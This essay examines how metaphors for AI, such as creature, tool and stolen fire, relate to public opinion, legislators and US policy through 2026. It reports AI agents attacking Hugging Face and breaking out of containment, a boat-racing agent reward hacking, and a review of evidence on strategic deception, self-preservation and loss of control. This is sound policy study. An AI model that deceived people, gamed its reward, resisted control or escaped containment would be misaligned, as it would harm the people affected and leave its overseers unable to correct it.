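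These results give a company little reason to expect that agent language will protect it. The students did not award damages or choose between laws, and they could give both the company and its chatbot a rating of 100. A court applying product liability law would mainly ask whether the product was defective, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the chatbot is the grammatical subject of a sentence.

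### Images and facts

The effect of a metaphor is easy to confuse with the effect of new information. Someone who reads and believes a forecast that AI could end humanity has a reason to change their mind about policy. A picture of the Terminator might also change their mind, but without giving them a reason. The experiments differ greatly in which of these effects they test.

| Experiment | What changed | Image or information? | Result |
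|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015 | "Beast" or "virus" | Mostly image | 61% and 53% chose patrols |
| Bingaman and colleagues, text | Promises or warnings about AI | Information | Small difference in support for AI |
| Bingaman and colleagues, pictures | Household devices, robots or film villains | Image | No clear effect alone |
| Pauketat and colleagues | Whether an AI has goals or feelings | Information | No consistent effect on support for bans |
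| "Dr. A.I." | Whether the AI or the company acts | Mostly wording | Almost identical averages |

None of these experiments compares alien, Promethean and product descriptions of AI, or includes a question about a particular law. So they can't show whether calling AI a new species would win votes for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, or whether calling it stolen fire would win support for a new Manhattan Project.

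A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether these metaphors change policy preferences. Researchers could give everyone the same short account of what AI can do, then add a sentence comparing it to a new species, to stolen fire or to a car with faulty brakes, or add nothing. Half of each group would also read that most experts expect people to keep control of AI, and the other half would read that most experts do not. Everyone would then separately rate a ban, a state-backed race, compulsory testing and a right to sue. If only the experts' forecast changed the ratings, campaigners could stop comparing AI to a new species without losing support. The researchers would need about 550 people for each metaphor to detect an effect as large as the one Bingaman and colleagues found.

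### The metaphors Americans choose

Outside experiments, people come up with their own metaphors. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked thousands of Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like". They sorted 11,790 usable answers with software and then by hand, and found 20 common types.

| Type of metaphor | Share of answers |
|---|---|
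| Tool | 10% |
| Brain | 10% |
| Search engine | 9% |
| Assistant | 8% |
| Robot | 8% |
| Genie | 4% |
| Lifeform | 2% |
| God | 1% |
| Thief | 0.5% |

"Tool" was the most common type, but only one in ten people chose it. Search engines and computers are tools too, so the tool frame is more popular than the first row suggests. Neither "alien" nor "product" was among the 20 types. These frames underlie some of the strictest proposals and much of the law now in force, but few members of the public seem to think of them unprompted.

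The people who compared AI to a god described something that knows everything and is always available, and most did not share Hogarth's fears. They tended to trust AI more than others did, as did those who compared it to a brain. People who called it a thief trusted it less. In Washington, people used the image of a genie out of its bottle to argue that limits on AI would not work, but many survey participants meant a genie that grants wishes. A coder who labelled all these answers "godlike" would group together people with nearly opposite attitudes.

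The type of metaphor people gave only modestly predicted their trust in AI. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how often people used AI explained 12% of the differences in trust. Adding the type of metaphor explained another 3%, and adding how warm, competent and humanlike the metaphor made AI sound explained 6% more. The researchers asked for the metaphor before they asked about trust, so thinking of AI as a thief may have lowered some people's trust. They did not ask about bans or liability, and someone who trusts a chatbot with their homework may still want the government to test it.

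### Legislators

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran an experiment with a think tank in which they emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Some received a story, for example about competition with China or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others received expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only basic information about the think tank. Every email included an invitation to a webinar on AI.

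The stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the basic email. If 10 in 100 legislators responded to the basic email, 13 would respond to a story. Expert information did about as well as the stories. In both political parties, messages about the economy and competition with other countries did about as well as messages about ethics and social effects.

Engagement here means clicking a link, or registering for or attending the webinar. Schiff and Schiff did not measure votes, bills or opinions about AI. A legislator who clicked on the story about Williams might have wanted to ban facial recognition, defend it or find out what it is. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, the journal article about the experiment, describes the emails as going to legislative offices, so some of the clicks may have come from staff. The stories were also accounts of real events, not metaphors.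 The experiment is good evidence that a story can get a politician's attention, but it cannot show that calling AI an alien or a product changes what politicians do.

Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, came closer to measuring decisions. He told the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, that he had briefed about 75 members of a Southern state legislature on real bills to see how the information changed their positions. For each member, he chose four of 16 bills at random. A researcher could use the same method for AI bills and include a metaphor in half of the briefings.

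Legislators may not react to metaphors as survey participants do. A participant can support a ban without consequences, while a legislator has to think about party leaders, voters and companies in the district. Legislators also hear from both sides, and in the survey by Bingaman and colleagues, people who read both statements about AI ended up close to those who had read neither. If experience with AI protects people from the effects of wording, as "Dr. A.I." proposes, a senator who has attended several hearings on AI may be harder to influence than a student. Legislators new to the subject may be easier to reach. Schiff and Schiff found that legislators were more likely to engage if their states had not yet passed any AI laws.

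Metaphors could still affect legislation through public opinion. Bingaman and colleagues found a shift of 0.17 standard deviations, enough to raise support for a proposal from about 47% to 53%. But they measured it only immediately after participants had read a single sentence, and the effect would have to last until people voted to matter in an election.

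## Whether interests, events or accuracy explain the choice of metaphor

In experiments, researchers assign metaphors at random, but politicians and company founders choose their own, so a metaphor could keep appearing beside a policy without causing it. They may pick a metaphor because it suits a policy or business they already have. A frightening event may change both how they talk and what they propose. Or they may use a metaphor because they think it is accurate, and persuade others because it is.

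### A creature and an accusation

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a conference in Berkeley that as a child he had been afraid of shapes in his dark bedroom, but when he turned on the light they were only clothes on a chair. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) argues that with AI, people turn on the light and find "true creatures". Clark complained that some people were spending huge sums to persuade the public that AI is "just a tool".

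Clark said that developers grow AI systems more than they make them, and so get something they could not have designed. He also said that Anthropic's latest model showed more signs of situational awareness, meaning a system's knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it. He compared this to a hammer coming off the production line and remarking that it was a hammer.

This is the alien frame, but he asked for disclosure rather than a ban or even a licence. He urged people who worry about jobs, children's safety or misaligned AI to force companies like his to publish what they know about each.

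Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", replied on social media that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture usually means that an industry controls its regulator, but Sacks meant that Anthropic was frightening governments into passing rules that it could easily follow and its smaller competitors could not. He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

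Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Anthropic's chief executive gave a fuller answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, including its lighter duties for smaller companies, and had proposed an early version of those duties. Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year, far too high for it to qualify for them.

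Amodei answers the claim about start-ups well, but he doesn't show that Anthropic gained nothing. SB 53 mostly required large developers to do what they already did, so supporting it was a small sacrifice for the company. Some of his later proposals would help Anthropic more directly. Quartz (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, with exemptions for weaker ones from start-ups and universities. He also wanted a crackdown on distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. A month earlier, Anthropic had accused the Chinese company Alibaba of doing this to its models on a record scale. A crackdown would certainly protect Anthropic's product, and it might also protect America's lead over China.

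Others in the dispute had interests too. Sacks invested in technology companies. Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", is a partner in a firm that has invested in it (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Jensen Huang, who considers the risks of AI overblown, runs Nvidia, which sells AI chips.

Timing is a better test than motive of whether Anthropic's founders adopted their fears to win favourable rules. Fears adopted for that purpose should have begun with the company in 2021, but theirs are older. In December 2016, when Clark and Amodei both worked at OpenAI, they published an account of an AI system that they were training to play a boat-racing game. Instead of finishing the race, the boat drove in circles, hitting walls and catching fire, because it could score more points that way. Amodei said at the time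 that the boat "explains the safety problem". The creature metaphor may be newer than the worry, since the title of their post referred to "faulty reward functions", which is how an engineer would describe a defect.

The dispute resumed in August 2026, when Sacks, who had by then left his post, wrote that Amodei thinks advanced AI is "too powerful to distribute", whereas his own side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize". Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that Sacks also warned of long queues of models waiting for approval, like those at the offices where Americans get driving licences. Kahn replied that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000.

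In this exchange Sacks accepted that AI is immensely powerful, but he and Amodei disagreed about who should have that power. This Promethean disagreement predicts their policies better than the argument over whether AI is a creature or a tool. Someone who wants to spread the power widely will dislike any rule that only a few companies can meet, even if AI turns out to be a creature.

### Words with two meanings

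Interests can also shape language without anyone planning it. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) examines words with a narrow technical meaning and a much richer everyday one. To an engineer, an AI "agent" can be a program that generates text, uses other software and repeats these steps until it reaches a stopping point. In ordinary speech, an agent is someone who acts on their own initiative and can be blamed for the result. A company benefits from the everyday meaning when it advertises, and can fall back on the technical one when a critic objects.

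LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight". They argue it feeds both hype and panic, because a reader who takes "agent" or "reasoning" in the everyday sense will expect too much of AI, whether good or bad. It also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. They want researchers to use plain technical terms, and they don't think scare quotes or a footnote excuse a misleading word.

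Clark's speech is a good test of the idea of glosslighting. "Creature" doesn't quite fit the definition, because it has no technical meaning to fall back on, though "situational awareness" does. In the speech Clark called AI "increasingly self-aware", but in a preamble to the published text he explained that his policy ideas do not depend on whether it is. His concern is that something complex is happening inside these systems that nobody can fully explain or predict. LaCroix and colleagues would presumably call this caveat a retreat, although Clark put it first. It also strengthens his argument for disclosure, because a company can publish its test results without settling whether its model is conscious.

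Another difficulty is that LaCroix and colleagues apply the word "strategic" to ambiguity whose effects a speaker could have foreseen, even if the speaker is sincere. This is a reasonable standard for criticising careless language, but it can't distinguish an executive who calls AI a creature to attract investors from one who believes it, and the interest explanation depends on that difference. They argue from examples and do not test whether ambiguous words changed any policy. They also write that hype and panic serve the same end, "the accumulation of capital", which is hard to apply to MIRI, a nonprofit whose proposals would close down much of the industry. They refer to the "tool-like character" of AI, although "tool" itself has two meanings.

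### Trump's words and the administration's actions

President Trump's language changed several times in the autumn of 2026, so we can check whether policy changed with it. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay that called for slower development and said that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

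Trump at first rejected a slowdown but said guardrails could be added, as Ingham reported on the Sunday in *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits* (2026). On the Monday he posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he added that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) quotes him mocking the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities", although Amodei had written about software and the internet.

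In the same series of posts, Trump took credit for stopping Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". This question fits badly with Sacks's accusation, because the same rules are unlikely to both protect Anthropic from competitors and ruin it.

Two weeks later, Trump announced an accord with the heads of AI companies that would include internal and external reviews of the technology (Scripps News, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). On 4 October he created a "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Its leaders are the director of national intelligence and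 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Trump said the task force would consult companies, public interest groups and religious organisations (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

In early November, a few days after the midterm elections, Trump told *60 Minutes* that AI's dangers were manageable and that he didn't mind guardrails. He was willing to work with Democrats on guardrails that did not leave the United States a distant second to China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) presents this as a new openness, but he had said much the same on 13 September, the day before the hoax posts. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form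 of robust regulation".

His words changed much more than the policy did. The strictest American action, the forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models, came in June, three months before he called the danger a hoax. After the hoax posts he agreed to reviews and set up a task force, though neither was binding regulation. Anyone predicting policy from his language would have wrongly expected a crackdown to follow a frightening speech and nothing to follow a dismissive one.

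The July attack doesn't explain his language well either, because he became more dismissive after it. He seems to have been reacting to the people who were warning about AI. In Britain in 2023, warnings from prominent people had made ministers' language less dismissive.

Trump's fear of losing to China is the most consistent part of his position, and it fits an explanation based on interests. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, argues that AI gives Trump nearly everything he likes in a story: a race that America is winning, enormous buildings, a rising stock market and experts to defy. Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting on falling prices, says more simply that Trump can't risk slowing the AI boom because it is all that holds up the American economy, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI安全之争持续发酵，特朗普再谈AI* (2026). Burry is a well-known sceptic about AI and probably exaggerates,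 but a president has an obvious reason to protect an investment boom, whether or not he uses a metaphor.

### Congress after the attack

Congress reacted very differently from Trump to the same news. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes at least five responses under way or in preparation by mid-September.

| Who | Response |
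|---|---|
| Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune | Negotiate a safety bill that both parties could support |
| Senator Hawley | Investigate OpenAI's part in the attack |
| Senator Sanders | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development |
| Representative Lieu | Require a "kill switch" |
| House Democrats | Create a select committee on AI if they won the House |

Hawley wrote to Altman about "AI models going rogue", a phrase that puts the initiative with the models, but he also blamed the company by calling its conduct "reckless". He asked 16 questions about the attack and OpenAI's response. Amy Klobuchar's language was much milder, and she promised "commonsense guardrails". Yet people close to the talks said that the main motive for her compromise bill was the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, who had given a literal warning that a race to build self-improving AI might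 lead to human extinction.

The attack explains the timing of these proposals better than their content. Hawley had sponsored a liability bill a year earlier, and Lieu's kill switch had appeared in California's vetoed SB 1047. A crisis lets policymakers bring out ideas they already have, and these proposals differ because each policymaker had a different idea ready. Clark had expected something like this in his speech, when he said a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things".

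OpenAI is a better example of an event changing behaviour. After the attack it paused parts of its training for two weeks and tightened its security. In September its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, announced that it would lobby Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and support global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". This doesn't necessarily contradict Altman's earlier objection to approval before release, but the company was asking for more regulation than before. It also had an interest in doing so, because a company that has just caused a serious incident will want to appear responsible and would rather its competitors had to slow down too.

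California's governor also signed two laws around this time. One directs a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess new advanced models by 2028, and the other requires a register of AI auditors by 2029. Neither law requires a kill switch. As in Australia after the Medicare breach, talk of rogue AI accompanied fairly ordinary rules about inspection.

### Which parts of the descriptions are accurate

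People may also call AI a creature or a tool because the evidence suggests to them that it is one. Milton Mueller, of Georgia Tech's school of public policy, thinks many policymakers have been misled. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he argues that AGI is an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance", and that belief in it encourages sweeping controls. If AGI is not coming, a law written to stop it will mainly burden ordinary software. Governments would do better to regulate particular uses of AI for the harm they do.

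The most systematic evidence on the other side is modest. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), three researchers independently rated 19 studies of properties that might help an AI system escape control. They asked whether each study measured what it was meant to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory, then judged how well the studies supported each property.

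They rated six of the eight properties "weakly plausible": strategic deception, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task, as the boat did), agency, self-preservation, persuasion, and pursuing the wrong goal in new situations. Deception had the broadest evidence, with seven assessments. The two studies of whether AI can copy itself without help had conflicting results. They rated situational awareness, which Clark had found so striking, "weakly implausible", because a model that seems to know about itself may only be repeating what it has memorised. But the review covers systems only up to mid-2025, and Clark was talking about a model released that September.

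Loss of control as a whole was also rated "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event. Uuk and colleagues found no study whose results were sure to apply in the real world, often because the tests were artificial. They warn that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically without taking unacceptable risks. Uuk and two co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so they had no obvious reason to understate the evidence. They also chose studies partly by how influential the studies were, which probably favoured striking results.

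The incidents of 2026 partly fill this gap because they happened outside any experiment designed to produce them. The July attack makes it harder to dismiss deception as something that appears only in contrived tests. But incidents are poor evidence of how common such behaviour is, since people hear about the agents that broke out and not about the many that followed instructions.

Neither the alien nor the tool description survives this evidence whole.

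| Claim | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|
| Alien: people cannot fully predict AI | Yes |
| Alien: AI may deceive people | Yes, in experiments and in the July attack, but not how often |
| Alien: AI chooses its own ultimate aims | Not shown; in July the agents were looking for answers to an assignment |
| Alien: people cannot stop it | Not so far; Hugging Face contained the agents |
| Tool: people set the task | Usually |
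| Tool: AI does only what people direct it to do | No |
| Tool: people can answer for what AI does | Yes, if the law says who they are |

The boat's designers chose the score, so an engineer can say that they built a bad tool, but nobody chose to have the boat circle while on fire, so Clark can say that the system did something of its own. Both descriptions are accurate about different parts of what happened, so a better experiment wouldn't necessarily make either side give up its metaphor.

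Mueller's argument is somewhat weaker here, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not have to be AGI to do damage. Even if AGI is a myth, there is a case for containing agents during training and reporting their escapes. Regulating particular uses, as he prefers, would also miss accidents in training, as product law does. His warning still applies to rules that depend on a vague idea of general intelligence, but much less to a bill that lists traits such as deception and hacking.

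Uuk and colleagues recommend steady investment in testing and monitoring rather than dismissal or alarm. They reason that a loss of control might be permanent, whereas weak evidence can be improved with more research. But they also tell regulators not to divert resources from better-established risks. Regulators can follow this advice without deciding whether AI is a creature, a tool or anything else.

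### Choosing metaphors on purpose

If interests and events influence metaphors so strongly, policymakers might try to choose theirs more carefully, as the European Parliament's research service suggested in June 2021. *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?* (Boucher, 2021) recommended naming particular techniques and uses, such as "biometric identification in public spaces", and relying less on words like "intelligence" and "trust" that make software sound human. It also suggested replacing the AI "race", which has one finish line and one winner, with an "AI Olympics" or "moonshots".

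Naming particular uses works well in legislation. The AI Act's ban on real-time biometric identification by police is far easier to apply than a ban on dangerous AI would be. Defining AI by its techniques has worked less well. Boucher praised the Commission's draft of the Act for listing machine learning, expert systems and statistics, but legislators later replaced the list with a broader definition based on a system's ability to infer how to produce outputs. General-purpose models are hard to define by use, because the same model may write a poem, diagnose an illness or break into a computer.

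The new metaphors, the Olympics and the moonshot, are less convincing. Boucher complained that talk of a race shows Europe "struggling for a bronze medal", but countries also compete for medals at the Olympics. The original moonshot was part of a race against the Soviet Union, and CNAS later used space travel to support its case for beating China. A minister could adopt either metaphor and keep the same policy and rival.

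One parliament also cannot change the language others use. Four years after the briefing, the White House called its plan "Winning the Race". Surveys found that Europeans mostly associated robots with production lines, but Boucher had also noticed that people often bring up the Terminator to make worries about AI look foolish. Trump brought up marching robots to the same effect in 2026. Amodei had not mentioned them, and choosing his words more carefully would hardly have stopped Trump from doing so.
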